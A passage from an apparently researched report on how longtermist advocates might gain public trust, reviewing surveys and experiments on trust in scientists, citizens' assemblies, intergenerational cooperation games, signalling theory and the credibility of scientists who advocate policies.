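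People who trusted major institutions were more supportive of these policies, as were people who expected the policies to work. Fairbrother and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent indifference to future generations is doubt about whether government action will do any good. Showing people how many others care does not address that doubt, because a taxpayer can learn that 80% of the country cares about future generations and still expect the government to waste the money. That share could well be lower if people were told the cost, since they judge choices harshly when the future gains at the expense of the present.

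None of these experiments measured trust in the speaker. In the bar-chart experiment, participants got their figures from researchers with no obvious stake in the answer. A longtermist organisation quoting the same figures would have a stake, and a suspicious listener might feel pressured to go along with the majority. The figures also describe support for things like a spending committee. Citing them as proof that most Americans support longtermism, a word few of them have heard, would give that listener a good reason for suspicion.

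### Congress, experts and voters

The 20 measures also differ in who would look after the future, so they allow a rough comparison between relying on experts and relying on elected politicians or voters.

| Measure | All | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress reports on the long-term effects of laws | 85.3% | 90.4% | 82.3% | 8 |
| US leaders get training on policies for future generations | 83.0% | 88.4% | 78.9% | 10 |
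| Easier access to polling places, to help younger generations vote | 82.1% | 92.4% | 72.2% | 20 |
| An outside council of members from universities and research centres | 72.8% | 84.1% | 62.8% | 21 |
| A semi-autonomous think tank of social policy researchers | 71.0% | 84.3% | 58.0% | 26 |

The two expert bodies are 12 to 14 points less popular than reports by Congress, and the parties disagree about them much more. This could mean that people don't want experts in charge, as an advocate of the shared-project frame might argue, but there are other possible explanations. Congress already exists, while the council and the think tank would be new, and some respondents may dislike creating new institutions. The think tank would also campaign for future generations, not just study them.

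Other measures in the table make distrust of experts a less convincing explanation. Experts would presumably have to provide the training for political leaders, which is almost as popular as the reports. Easier access to polling places needs no experts, yet the parties disagree about it nearly as much as about the council. People may be happy with expert advice as long as elected politicians remain in charge, but showing this would require an experiment that varies only who decides.

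Most Republicans support even the think tank. None of the five measures would let ordinary citizens make the decisions themselves, as the residents' panel would in the invented appeal for wastewater testing.

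## Do people trust decisions more when the public shares in making them?

Communicators who use an expert-project message ask listeners to rely on specialists, while those who use a shared-project message offer them a say. How much that offer appeals to listeners depends partly on what they already think of experts. If most people resented experts, almost any alternative would look better.

### What do people think of scientists?

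Most people think well of scientists. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, report a survey of 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Respondents rated scientists on the three parts of Mayer and colleagues' model of trust, and on openness, which includes listening to feedback.

| Quality | Average rating (1–5) | One of the answers behind it |
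|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.02 | 78% think scientists are qualified to do high-impact research |
| Integrity | 3.58 | 57% think most scientists are honest |
| Benevolence | 3.55 | 56% think most scientists care about people's well-being |
| Openness | 3.33 | 42% think scientists pay attention to others' views |

The overall average was 3.62, and no country's average was low. Many of the people who didn't call scientists honest were undecided; 31% chose the midpoint, and only 11% thought most scientists were dishonest.

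Most listeners therefore already believe the line "We are specialists who have studied outbreaks for years" from the invented appeal for wastewater testing, but they have more doubts about whether the specialists will listen. Cologna and colleagues recommend that scientists hold genuine dialogues with the public instead of lecturing it. That seems sensible, though a single survey can't show that listening would raise trust.

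The public also wants scientists to take part in public life. In the survey, 83% agreed that scientists should communicate with the public about science. Only 23% objected to scientists advocating specific policies, and only 21% objected to their being more involved in policymaking. About a quarter neither agreed nor disagreed with such statements. The survey asked about scientists' involvement in policymaking, but not whether they should have the final say.

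Respondents wanted scientists to give the highest priority to public health (4.49 out of 5), followed by energy (4.38) and poverty (4.09). Military technology came last (3.10). People who thought scientists focused too much on military technology trusted them less. Experts who work on pandemic prevention start with an advantage, since their work is a form of public health.

*How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* found that perceived competence mattered about equally for trust in every type of scientist, while perceived morality mattered more for those who worked on contentious public topics. Many longtermists are philosophers rather than scientists, but they also work on disputed questions. Specialists in AI risk may therefore gain less trust than they expect from proving that they know their subject.

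People can trust scientists without trusting a government to act on their advice. Someone could trust the scientists who test wastewater, for example, but not the ministry that receives the results. Cologna and colleagues found no reliable correlation between countries' trust in scientists and their trust in government (*r* = 0.14).

### Parliament, referendums and citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, selected largely at random, who hear from experts, discuss an issue and make recommendations. Supporters hope that it will make decisions more legitimate, even to people who don't attend and don't like the result. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, tested this on 1,309 Irish adults.

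Participants first said whether Ireland should introduce a basic income of €200 a week for every adult, which would replace most other benefits and require higher taxes. They then read an invented account of how the country had made the decision. The decision in the account was always the opposite of what the participant wanted, because people who get what they want tend to find any procedure fair.

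In a third of the accounts, there was no assembly. In another third, an assembly recommended what the reader wanted, but the final decision overruled it. In the rest, the assembly recommended the opposite and the final decision followed its advice. Half the participants read that parliament made the final decision, and half that voters made it in a referendum. Everyone then rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the decision, from 0 to 10. The paper's regression results give these averages:

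| Who made the final decision | Citizens' assembly | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | None | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament | Overruled | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Parliament | Followed | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Referendum | None | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Referendum | Overruled | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Referendum | Followed | 6.9 | 7.1 |

The referendum made the biggest difference. People on the losing side thought a referendum without an assembly was fairer than a parliamentary decision that followed an assembly's advice. Averaged across referendums and parliamentary decisions, an assembly raised perceived fairness by 0.96 points when the decision followed its advice and by 0.45 when it didn't. It raised acceptance by 0.58 points when the decision followed its advice, but had no detectable effect otherwise.

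Germann and colleagues expected people to mind more when politicians overruled an assembly than when voters did, but found no reliable difference. Overruling an assembly also didn't make the process seem less fair than having no assembly at all. The researchers warn that people might react worse if assemblies were overruled repeatedly.

Every decision in the experiment went against the participant, so an assembly whose advice was ignored had always agreed with the participant. Participants whose assembly was ignored may have minded that, or may have minded coming so close to winning, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

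Governments often reject an assembly's advice. Germann and colleagues cite the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, where the government rejected 53% of the recommendations, watered down or otherwise modified 37%, and left only 10% intact.

Even in Ireland, where assemblies helped bring about the legalisation of abortion and same-sex marriage, the study's participants did not pay close attention to procedure. Shortly after reading the account, 22% could not say whether an assembly had been involved, and only about 40% remembered the whole process and its outcome. The results were similar among those who remembered. But a real assembly, which people might hear about once on the news, would probably make less of an impression than one they had just read about.

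### Do assemblies do better than experts?

*Deliberative, Representative, or Both?* (Graham, 2026) reports an experiment that compared citizens' assemblies with experts, which the Irish experiment didn't do. It involved 2,376 people and covered 42 policy issues. It compared decisions made without outside advice with decisions informed by experts, citizens' assemblies, public meetings, written consultations, opinion polls or interest groups.

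Citizens' assemblies raised perceived legitimacy, but ranked in the middle of the sources of advice. Experts raised it more, as did written consultations, which also involve the public. Polling was the only source that lowered it.

This counts against the idea that a shared-project frame must work better than an expert-project frame. It also suggests that wording matters less than one might hope. Graham varied whether the description of an assembly emphasised its careful discussion, its resemblance to the wider public, or both, and this made no noticeable difference. The type of decision the assembly advised on mattered more. Any kind of advice made a parliamentary decision seem more legitimate, but advice added nothing to a referendum, which people already considered more legitimate.

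Graham and the Irish researchers agree that referendums do well, but differ somewhat on whether advice helps losers accept defeat. In Graham's experiment, advice raised legitimacy most among people who disliked the decision, but did not make them more willing to accept it. In Ireland, an assembly slightly increased acceptance if the final decision followed its advice. Graham's experiment has the advantage of covering 42 issues, because reactions to basic income may not be typical.

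Neither experiment measured trust in the people making the decision. Someone may think a process is fairer with an assembly because they distrust the politicians and want somebody to watch them.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment conducted in December 2025 in seven countries, including the United States, China and India. People tended to prefer public governance of AI to self-regulation by companies, and international collaboration to national authority. "Public" here means oversight by public authorities, so the result doesn't show whether people want to make the decisions themselves.

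### Who values a citizens' assembly?

In Ireland, an assembly's benefits appeared among people with low trust in politicians, which Germann and colleagues defined as a score of 5 or less out of 10. Among people with higher trust, an assembly had no detectable effect on perceived fairness or acceptance, even when the decision followed its advice. A referendum also had a larger effect on people with low trust, but it slightly improved the ratings of people with higher trust too.

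Other research has found that disaffected people are more open to assemblies. In a study of Western European countries, Pilet and colleagues (2023) found that support was strongest among people with less education, little confidence in their own political competence and hostility to elites. *Catching the deliberative wave* (Goldberg and Bächtiger, 2022) found that Germans generally preferred citizens' forums that only give advice, but disaffected citizens were more willing to give the forums power.

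An assembly might therefore help longtermists most with people who suspect an elite of trying to run their lives. But these people also care about results. Pilet and colleagues found that support for assemblies depended partly on whether respondents expected to like their decisions. Someone who expects an assembly to raise their taxes for the sake of people in 200 years may not support it.

People can favour assemblies because they hope to win and still give them some credit after losing. Everyone in the Irish experiment lost, yet they still preferred some procedures to others. The researchers also checked whether participants had changed their minds about basic income, since that would have turned some losers into winners, and found that such changes were equally common in all six groups.

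People may also judge an assembly by who its members are. Germann's *Mini-publics, (lack of) representativeness, and legitimacy beliefs* reports a later experiment with 1,308 people. It again found that an assembly can substantially raise perceived legitimacy, but that even minor biases in its membership can make it seem less legitimate. An assembly on the long-term future would be especially prone to this problem if people who already cared about the subject were more likely to accept an invitation.

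### A game in which the next group pays

People who value a procedure may still use it to make bad decisions. Future generations can't vote, so giving power to present voters could let them take more for themselves. Hauser, Rand and colleagues examined this in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), using a game in which selfishness harms only those who come later.

1. Five people form a "generation" and share a pool of 100 units.
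2. Each can take between 0 and 20 units, which they keep.
3. If together they take 50 or fewer, the pool refills for the next generation. If they take more, it stays empty and every later group gets nothing.
4. There is an 80% chance that another generation follows, so a game lasts five generations on average.

A fair share is 10 units each. A purely selfish player takes 20, because the damage falls on the next group, which can't reciprocate.

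When everyone chose for themselves, 68% of players took 10 units or fewer. Yet only four of the 18 games that continued to a second generation had a full pool for it. Two pools were left by the third generation, and none by the fourth.

In another 20 games, players voted on how much each person should take, and everyone received the median, the middle of the five votes. All 20 pools survived to the end of their games.

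A simplified calculation shows how much of this is due to the voting rule. Suppose groups form at random, cooperators take or vote for exactly 10, and everyone else wants more. When players choose individually, all five must cooperate because a single greedy player breaks the limit, whereas three cooperators are enough under a median vote. Hauser and colleagues found that the share of cooperators was also higher under voting, at 88%.

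| Share of cooperators | Chance that a group saves the pool by individual choice | Chance that it saves the pool by median vote |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.68⁵ ≈ 15% | about 81% |
| 88% | 0.88⁵ ≈ 53% | about 99% |

Changing the rule alone raises the chance that the pool survives from 15% to 81%. The extra cooperators account for the rest of the increase. They would not have been enough under individual choice, because a group drawn from people of whom 88% cooperate would still exhaust the pool nearly half the time.

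Hauser and colleagues attribute the extra cooperation to reassurance. Some people are willing to leave something for the next group, but not if a neighbour will take it anyway, and a binding vote removes that worry. Another possibility is that people give up less by voting generously, because one person's vote often doesn't change the result. A post about the research on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics leaves open whether voting made more people feel responsible for the future or gave confidence to those who already did.

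To work well, the vote had to bind everyone. In a third version, three players were bound by a vote among themselves while the other two took what they liked, and many more pools failed. In simulations using the players' real decisions, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations under full voting, compared with 1.5% under partial voting.

Voting also worked fairly well when the researchers made it harder to be generous. Each 10-unit cut in the amount a group could safely take lowered the probability of saving a pool by about 15 percentage points, and a 10-point drop in the chance of another generation lowered it by about 5 points.

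The game is good evidence that institutions can turn widespread concern for later groups into cooperation. It doesn't show that voting makes people trust each other, because a binding vote makes players less vulnerable to greedy members of their own group and so lets them cooperate without trusting anyone.

The game also did not compare voters with experts. An honest expert who gave everyone 10 units would have saved every pool too. Voting succeeds only when most people are willing to leave something behind. Players in the game knew exactly how much to leave and that leaving it would work, which is rarely true of long-term policies.

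### Will the government deliver?

People who would leave something for the next generation may not believe their government will pass it on. *Governing for Future Generations* (Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues, 2021), by the same team that measured concern for future people in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China, compared the effects of that concern and political trust. It used surveys of 4,723 people about the same two kinds of policy, which would reduce global warming or the national debt but burden people alive today.

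In all four countries, trust in parliament predicted support for these policies better than concern for future generations did. In Spain, 83% of respondents rated their concern for the quality of life of people not yet born at 5 or more out of 10, but only 55% rated their trust in parliament that highly.

Trust was a better predictor than concern of people's confidence that a policy would help, with a coefficient more than twice as large. Concern better predicted their willingness to accept a lower standard of living for the sake of the future.

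Much of the effect of trust may come from this confidence. The link between trust and support shrank by more than 60% when the researchers accounted for confidence, and by 70% when they also accounted for willingness to sacrifice. This fits the idea that trust works mainly by making people believe in the policy, but doesn't prove it. People who like a policy for other reasons may also persuade themselves that it will work. The surveys also didn't ask which party people supported, and supporters of the governing party may both trust parliament more and like its policies more.

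One part of the study was an experiment that randomly assigned respondents to one of two questions. Some said how much future people would benefit if the government succeeded in reducing warming or debt, and others said how much they would benefit if it announced policies intended to do so. In every country except China, people expected less benefit from the announcement. That is reasonable rather than cynical, because announced policies can fail. But anyone asking the public to pay now for benefits after 2100 can promise only policies intended to produce them.

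The researchers also tested whether people reason like economists, who often say that we should sacrifice less for future generations if they will be richer than us. But respondents who expected living standards to rise were more willing to sacrifice. Optimism seems to go with believing that the government can get things done.

More recent work suggests that people's circumstances matter too. In a survey of 123,502 people in 34 European countries, Law and colleagues found that those who felt better off also felt more obliged to make sacrifices for future lives, especially in countries with less inequality. They cite earlier research linking inequality to lower social trust, which might partly explain the finding.

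An assembly can reassure people that someone like them had a say, but it may do little to convince them that a tax will prevent a pandemic or that a ministry will spend the money well. They may prefer to hear from experts on those questions, which could explain why experts did so well in Graham's ranking, although the experiment didn't test this.

### Wales and the European Union

Two governments have tried to make care for future generations a shared project. In 2014 the Welsh Government sponsored a national conversation called "The Wales We Want", which asked people what kind of country they wanted to leave their children and grandchildren. More than 6,000 people took part, many of them in local discussions run by volunteers. In 2015 the Welsh legislature passed the Well-being of Future Generations Act. The act set national goals, created a Future Generations Commissioner, and required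 public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and involve the people affected.

The conversation's effect is hard to judge. Ministers had proposed a law on sustainable development before it began, so they would probably have passed some version of the Act anyway. The participants were volunteers who made up about 0.2% of the Welsh population, so even if they came to trust their government more, this would tell us little about everyone else. No study seems to have compared public trust before and after the conversation.

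The European Union chose its participants more carefully. Between September and November 2025, 150 people from all 27 member states met over three weekends, two in Brussels and one online, to discuss how to make the EU fair for current and future generations. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), recruiters went door to door to select them by lottery, aiming for a mix of ages, backgrounds and attitudes to the EU. External experts advised the panel, which made 24 recommendations. The Commission published its first strategy on intergenerational fairness in March 2026.

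Other people could contribute too, but few did. The Commission's online platform had 215,000 visitors but received 179 contributions. A separate call for evidence received 106 responses, including 28 from citizens and 46 from non-governmental organisations. The strategy was also partly an expert project, since about 500 people, including Commission staff and outside experts, took part in a third process to develop policy ideas.

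The panel's priorities differed from those of a typical longtermist. Seven of its recommendations were about education, and others covered housing, pensions, farming, health care and defence. Many of these would mainly benefit people alive today. The panel also asked for limits on AI and better preparation for crises, which longtermists would welcome. But advocates who invite the public to share in the project have to expect its aims to change.

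The panel had some visible influence on the strategy. Its members asked for a renewed contract between generations, and the Commission centred the strategy on a "new intergenerational contract". Elsewhere the influence is harder to trace. The Commission says that a recommendation to strengthen European identity is "acknowledged" in its plans for cultural exchange, which is too vague to show what effect the recommendation had. Some recommendations went beyond the EU's powers, so the Commission merely invites the European Parliament and the member states' governments to consider what they could do. *The EU Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (Winzer, 2026), an assessment by a campaign group for future generations, calls the panel a key driver of the strategy.

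In its *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness*, the European Commission calls the result "a project of trust and cooperation" and hopes it will help restore trust in public institutions. As evidence, the Commission counts visitors, comments and endorsements and describes the panel's members as committed and constructive, but it does not report whether they or anyone else came to trust the EU more.

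The members' own trust would matter little, because there are about three million EU citizens for each of them. The panel can have a wider effect only if other people hear about it, believe its members were a fair sample, and see the Commission act on their recommendations. In the Irish experiment, people learned all they needed to know about the assembly from a few sentences, but a European who wants to know what became of the panel's 24 recommendations has to compare them with a strategy that seldom makes clear whether a recommendation was accepted or rejected.

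## Can a message change what listeners think the speaker wants?

Listeners have to infer what a speaker wants from what the speaker says and does, so a message can reassure them less if speakers with different motives would also have sent it. The European Commission, for example, called its strategy a project of trust. Officials might do that whether they sincerely wanted to share decisions or only wanted to look as if they did.

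### When do words reveal anything?

Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker and doesn't commit them to anything. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) calls it "plain conversation". It can be perfectly informative, as when two climbers on the same rope have no reason to lie to each other about a loose rock. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the speaker can reveal everything they know when both people want exactly the same outcome, but the listener might as well ignore the speaker when one person's gain is the other's loss.

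Most persuasion falls in between. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) analysed a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't and whose interests partly differ from the listener's. They proved that such a speaker will in effect reveal only a range in which the truth lies. The closer the two people's interests are, the more the listener can learn.

Suppose the seriousness of a risk is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and only the speaker knows it. The public wants to spend an amount equal to the risk, while the speaker always wants to spend 10 more. The public can't believe an exact figure, because the speaker would exaggerate it. But the speaker can credibly say "low" (below 30) or "high" (above 30), and the public will then spend the midpoint of the range, 15 or 65. If the true figure is exactly 30, the speaker wants to spend 40,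 which is equally far from 15 and 65. Below 30 the speaker prefers 15, and above 30 they prefer 65, so they have no reason to lie. If the speaker wanted to spend at least 25 more than the public did, nothing the speaker said would be informative.

A longtermist who wants to spend somewhat more on pandemics than the public does can therefore still tell people something useful about pandemics. Statements about the speaker's own motives are harder to believe, because sincere speakers and power-seekers both want to seem sincere. If one sentence worked best, both would say it, and it would no longer help listeners tell them apart.

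### Acts that cost a power-seeker more

A costly signal can persuade people when words do not. In the classic example, from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), employers cannot tell which applicants will be good at a job. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 in money and effort, but costs the more productive ones only 0.5. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else.

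Suppose "enough" is 1.5 units. Less productive applicants would have to spend 1.5 to raise their wage by 1, so they don't get the education. More productive applicants spend only 0.75 for the same raise, so they do, and the employer can tell the two groups apart. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has this result. Education makes nobody better at the job in this example, and the employer can learn from it only because it costs less productive applicants more.

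Listeners cannot tell whether an organisation seeks power from how much it spends on advertising. A longtermist organisation could spend $1 million on advertisements with the message that the future belongs to everyone, but a power-seeking organisation could buy the same advertisements for the same price. Giving up control is better evidence, because a power-seeker wants to keep control. Someone who wants only to prevent pandemics loses less than a power-seeker would by letting outsiders block their decisions, provided they expect the outsiders to be sensible.

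Spence distinguishes signals, which people can choose, from traits such as race and sex, which they can't. One concern in the 2023 post about longtermists and power is that listeners draw conclusions from the fact that many longtermists are wealthy white men. An organisation can choose different spokespeople, but that choice isn't much of a signal, since a power-seeking organisation could make it just as easily.

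### How far should a listener change their mind?

Bayes' rule shows how much each kind of evidence should matter. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a speaker seeks power for its own sake. Out of 100 such speakers, the listener would expect 30 to be power-seekers and 70 to be sincere. The listener estimates how many in each group would behave as this speaker did, then works out what share of those are power-seekers. All percentages in this example are invented.

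| What the speaker does | Sincere speakers who do it | Power-seekers who do it | Chance that this speaker seeks power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "this is everyone's project" | 63 (90%) | 24 (80%) | 24 ÷ 87 ≈ 28% |
| Says it, when fewer sincere speakers would | 42 (60%) | 24 (80%) | 24 ÷ 66 ≈ 36% |
| Accepts a binding outside veto | 42 (60%) | 3 (10%) | 3 ÷ 45 ≈ 7% |
| Does not accept a veto | 28 (40%) | 27 (90%) | 27 ÷ 55 ≈ 49% |

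The same words reassure one listener slightly and make another more suspicious. A listener can become more suspicious without thinking the speaker is lying, if they think a sincere person would be more likely to talk about something else, such as wastewater.

Leaving out a reassuring phrase can change listeners' suspicion more than including it. Suppose 70 of 100 speakers are sincere and 30 seek power, and 90% of the sincere speakers and 80% of the power-seekers say that the project belongs to everyone. Those who don't say it are 7 sincere speakers and 6 power-seekers, so the chance that one of them seeks power is 6 ÷ 13, or 46%. Where nearly every advocate uses the phrase, a speaker has to use it to avoid looking bad, even though using it lowers the chance only from 30% to 28%.

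Few messages could win over a hostile listener. Even with the more favourable figures, someone whose suspicion starts at 70% would still be at 67% after hearing the words. Accepting the veto would reduce their suspicion to 28%, about where the first listener started.

The most disputable assumption is that 60% of sincere speakers would accept a veto. A strong longtermist may believe that a single foolish veto could lead to the loss of 10¹⁴ lives, and the more sincerely they believe it, the more reason they have to refuse. If only 20% of sincere speakers would accept, a refusal raises the listener's suspicion only from 30% to about 33%. This small increase is fair to those who refuse, but it leaves most sincere longtermists without a good way to show they are not power-seekers.

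A veto over the speaker's decisions also limits what the speaker can do, whatever anyone's motives are. It would partly address Torres's worry about longtermist ideas and Crary's about accountability, which proof of the speaker's sincerity would not answer. For this to work, outsiders must be able to check whether the speaker can take the veto back and who holds it, since many power-seekers would accept a veto held by their friends.

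### What happens when listeners notice the tactic?

People know a good deal about how others try to persuade them. In Friestad and Wright's *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), consumers learn about marketers' goals and tactics and use this knowledge to judge both the product and the marketer. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes persuasion knowledge as familiarity with common tactics, together with assumptions about what marketers hope to gain by using them.

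In the Bayesian example, a listener who learns that "this is everyone's project" scored highest in a message test may expect every competent advocate to say it, whatever their motives. If all sincere people and all power-seekers would say it, hearing it leaves the listener's suspicion at 30%. If the listener thinks power-seekers study message tests more closely than sincere people do, hearing it raises their suspicion. Knutsson's complaint about "super-strategic" longtermists has this effect on anyone who believes it.

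Noticing a tactic does not always lead people to reject the message, though. A doctor who shows a smoker a photograph of a diseased lung is plainly using a tactic, but most smokers would still think the doctor wants them to live. Listeners also have to be on their guard to notice a tactic. The British teenagers who watched MacAskill's talk had little reason to suspect a philosopher of using one, which may be partly why the selector could not remember many of them mentioning power.

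### Arguing against one's own interest

If listeners ask who else would say the same thing, they should be most impressed by speakers who had a reason not to say it. Psychologists have been testing this prediction since at least the 1940s.

An experiment by Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) concerned a polluted river in a small town in the American West. The town's main employer could either change its waste disposal quickly and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk polluting the river for good. Participants read a speech in which a lawyer running for mayor argued for protecting the river. Some learned that the lawyer had worked with industrial interests, and others that the lawyer had worked with environmentalists. The audience for the speech also varied, and was either the company's workers or a group of environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

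Wood (1978) reported in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* that a lawyer was less persuasive when the lawyer's background or audience could explain the speech. Participants thought a lawyer with an environmentalist past was sincere but had a biased view of the facts, while they thought one who told environmentalists what they wanted to hear was insincere.

Longtermists can face both complaints, one-sidedness and insincerity. When a philosopher who has spent a career on future generations says that they matter, listeners may think the philosopher sincere but one-sided. The shared-project frame is more likely to seem insincere, because a speaker who uses it with a public audience is telling the public that it should be in charge. A speaker would be more convincing if they told that audience something unwelcome, such as what the programme will cost in taxes, or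 told longtermist donors that ordinary people should decide how to spend the money.

Wood lists nine earlier studies with results that fit this explanation, including one by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966). Speakers whose position didn't match their background or situation generally seemed more honest, sincere, expert and impartial, and were more persuasive. But Koeske and Crano (1968) found that, compared with a speaker about whom people had no expectations, a speaker who said what people expected was slightly less credible but just as persuasive. Few of these studies checked what participants had expected, so some of those that found no effect may have done so because their participants weren't surprised.

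Wood also doubted that the advantage would hold when listeners strongly disagree. A listener who finds a position absurd may refuse to believe that the facts led anyone to it, and look for another reason the speaker holds it. This could be a serious problem for anyone arguing that today's budget should take into account people who will live thousands of years from now.

Arguing against one's own interest is also hard to define, because it depends on what the listener thinks that interest is. When the chief executives of AI companies signed the 2023 statement about extinction, one person could reasonably see companies admitting that their product is dangerous, while another could see them asking for rules that would keep out competitors.

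### Practising what you preach

Climate researchers who advise people to use less energy provide a cleaner test, because it is obvious what following their own advice would mean. In 2016, Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber reported that Americans found a climate researcher much less credible after learning that the researcher had a large carbon footprint. In an Indiana University press release, *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible when they practice what they preach* (2016), Attari said that climate researchers, including the study's three authors, should work hard to reduce their own emissions.

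The same team repeated the test in a larger experiment. In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) asked 3,646 Americans to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher with over 150 publications. He advises the audience to fly less, use less energy at home and take public transport, then recommends one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. Someone in the audience asks how much energy he uses himself. In half the versions, he has a modest home, a low energy bill and efficient appliances. In the other half, he has a large home and a high energy bill, and has done nothing to change either.

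Participants then rated his credibility on six questions, which the researchers combined into a scale from −1 to +1.

| Experiment | Low energy use at home | High energy use at home | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | +0.55 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| 2019 | +0.51 | +0.07 | 0.44 |

These differences are large and replicated, but they probably overstate how much people doubted his motives. Only one of the six questions is about whether his advocacy is sincere. Two others are about whether his behaviour is consistent with his advice and whether he has good reasons for his behaviour. Anyone who had just read about the large house would mark him down on those two, even if they thought he was sincere. Each question can change the total by up to 0.33, so these two could in theory account for the whole difference.

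Support for most of the policies was about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale when the researcher used a lot of energy at home. The exception was renewable energy, the most popular policy, for which the difference was only 0.07 points and not statistically significant. This effect on policy support is harder to explain away, because the merits of a carbon tax don't depend on how much energy the researcher uses. Listeners seem to have judged the proposal by the researcher's behavior.

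Attari and colleagues also found that people who thought the researcher more credible were much more likely to support his policy, but some participants probably found him credible because they already liked the policy. For nuclear power, each additional point of credibility went with 0.94 more points of support. If credibility had caused all of this difference, a 0.44-point fall in credibility should have reduced support by about 0.4 points, roughly twice the actual effect.

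A separate experiment with 1,772 people tested whether a researcher can recover lost credibility. Some participants read that the researcher had once used a lot of energy at home but had since moved to a smaller house, insulated it and installed solar panels. Others read that he had only put in efficient light bulbs and adjusted the thermostat. Both changes brought his credibility back to about the level of a researcher who had always used little energy. The same was true of researchers who flew less or gave up flying.

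Attari and colleagues present this as good news for communicators, but it doesn't fit well with the theory of costly signals. Almost anyone can afford a few light bulbs, including someone with bad motives. Behavioral Scientist's *No One’s Perfect* adds that participants cared more about energy use at home than about flying, although flying contributes far more to a typical researcher's footprint. People seem to have considered whether the speaker's conduct matched the advice, without working out how much the speaker had sacrificed or achieved.

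This is encouraging for longtermists because even small changes in conduct might reassure listeners, but power-seekers can make small changes too, so listeners have reason to be careful. Longtermists also have no obvious equivalent of a home energy bill, because someone who says that a project belongs to everyone practises what they preach by letting other people make decisions, which listeners rarely see. In these experiments, the researchers told participants about the light bulbs, so participants didn't have to judge whether they were real. The participants were also more liberal and better educated than Americans in general, and nobody checked whether the effects lasted.

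### Does advocating a policy make a scientist look suspect?

Many scientists avoid recommending policies because they fear the public will see them as campaigners. Several experiments suggest they worry too much. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed a nationally representative sample of American adults Facebook posts by a fictional climate scientist. ScienceBlog reported in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* that five of the six advocacy statements tested did not harm the credibility of the scientist or of other climate scientists. According to PsyPost, the exception was a call to build more nuclear power plants.

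The 2019 experiment on carbon footprints had a similar result. Recommending nuclear power lowered the researcher's credibility by about 0.07 on the scale from −1 to +1, as did recommending measures to stabilise the population. The researcher's high energy use at home lowered it six times as much. A controversial recommendation may therefore reduce an advocate's credibility, but much less than visibly ignoring their own advice would.

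In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues measured why people thought a scientist was sharing information, as well as how credible the scientist seemed. The scientists gave only information, recommended an uncontroversial solution or recommended a controversial one, on the topics of flu, marijuana, climate change and severe weather. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) review this and other work in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, and conclude that advocacy damages credibility, if at all, only when the policy is very specific or highly controversial.

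They also describe a study by Cologna and colleagues (2021), in which advocacy made a hypothetical scientist seem less objective but no less honest or trustworthy. Advocacy also made people more likely to think the scientist was acting in society's interest. This is some of the best evidence that what speakers say can improve how listeners see their intentions, and it shows why studies need to measure perceived objectivity and intent separately.

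Van Sebille and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 996 Dutch adults, using an article in which a professor discussed replacing garden tiles with plants. About half read a neutral version. The others read a version in which he also urged everyone to get rid of their tiles, gave his opinion as a scientist and mentioned that he had recently removed his own. The researchers had predicted no difference, but readers of the second version found him more credible overall, and particularly in his sensitivity and care for society, though they were no more likely to feel called to action.

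We can't attribute this result to advocacy alone, because the longer version also acknowledged uncertainty and described the professor following his own advice. The carbon-footprint experiments suggest that following one's own advice would help by itself. Garden tiles are also among the least controversial topics in climate policy. A longtermist who calls for better pandemic preparation may be in a similar position to this professor, but one who calls for a halt to AI research is closer to the scientist who recommended nuclear power.

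Speakers may keep listeners' trust if they are open about wanting to persuade. Van Sebille and colleagues cite an experiment by Rabinovich and colleagues (2012) in which a persuasive tone reduced trust in scientists, apparently because people had expected them to inform. When the scientists were open about their motives, trust did not fall. Plant's objection to the polemical tone of MacAskill's book fits this pattern.

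Taking sides in an election seems to be much riskier. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden. Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* summarises a preregistered experiment, published in 2023, on how people reacted to the endorsement. Trump supporters trusted *Nature* much less, requested far fewer of its articles about vaccines and lost some trust in scientists generally. Biden supporters' trust rose only slightly, and most of the increases were not statistically significant. Pielke is a critic of such endorsements, but this asymmetry is a good reason for a movement already under suspicion to avoid them. Bankman-Fried's election spending was a more forceful intervention than an editorial.

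### Twenty messages about climate scientists

These experiments used different speakers, audiences and measures, so researchers can't rank the messages by comparing the results. A large American study should make ranking easier. *Preregistration* (2026), dated 15 April, sets out a plan to test 20 messages designed to raise trust in climate scientists, all against the same control group. Research teams submitted more than 100 proposals, and an expert panel chose the best.

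Participants read one message or, in three of the versions, chat with an AI model. The control group reads about neckties, baseball or dancing. Everyone then rates climate scientists' competence, integrity, benevolence and openness on scales from 0 to 100. They also divide real money between themselves and the American Meteorological Society, and can sign up for a climate scientist's newsletter. About a week later, the researchers will again question the control group and the people who received the five most effective messages.

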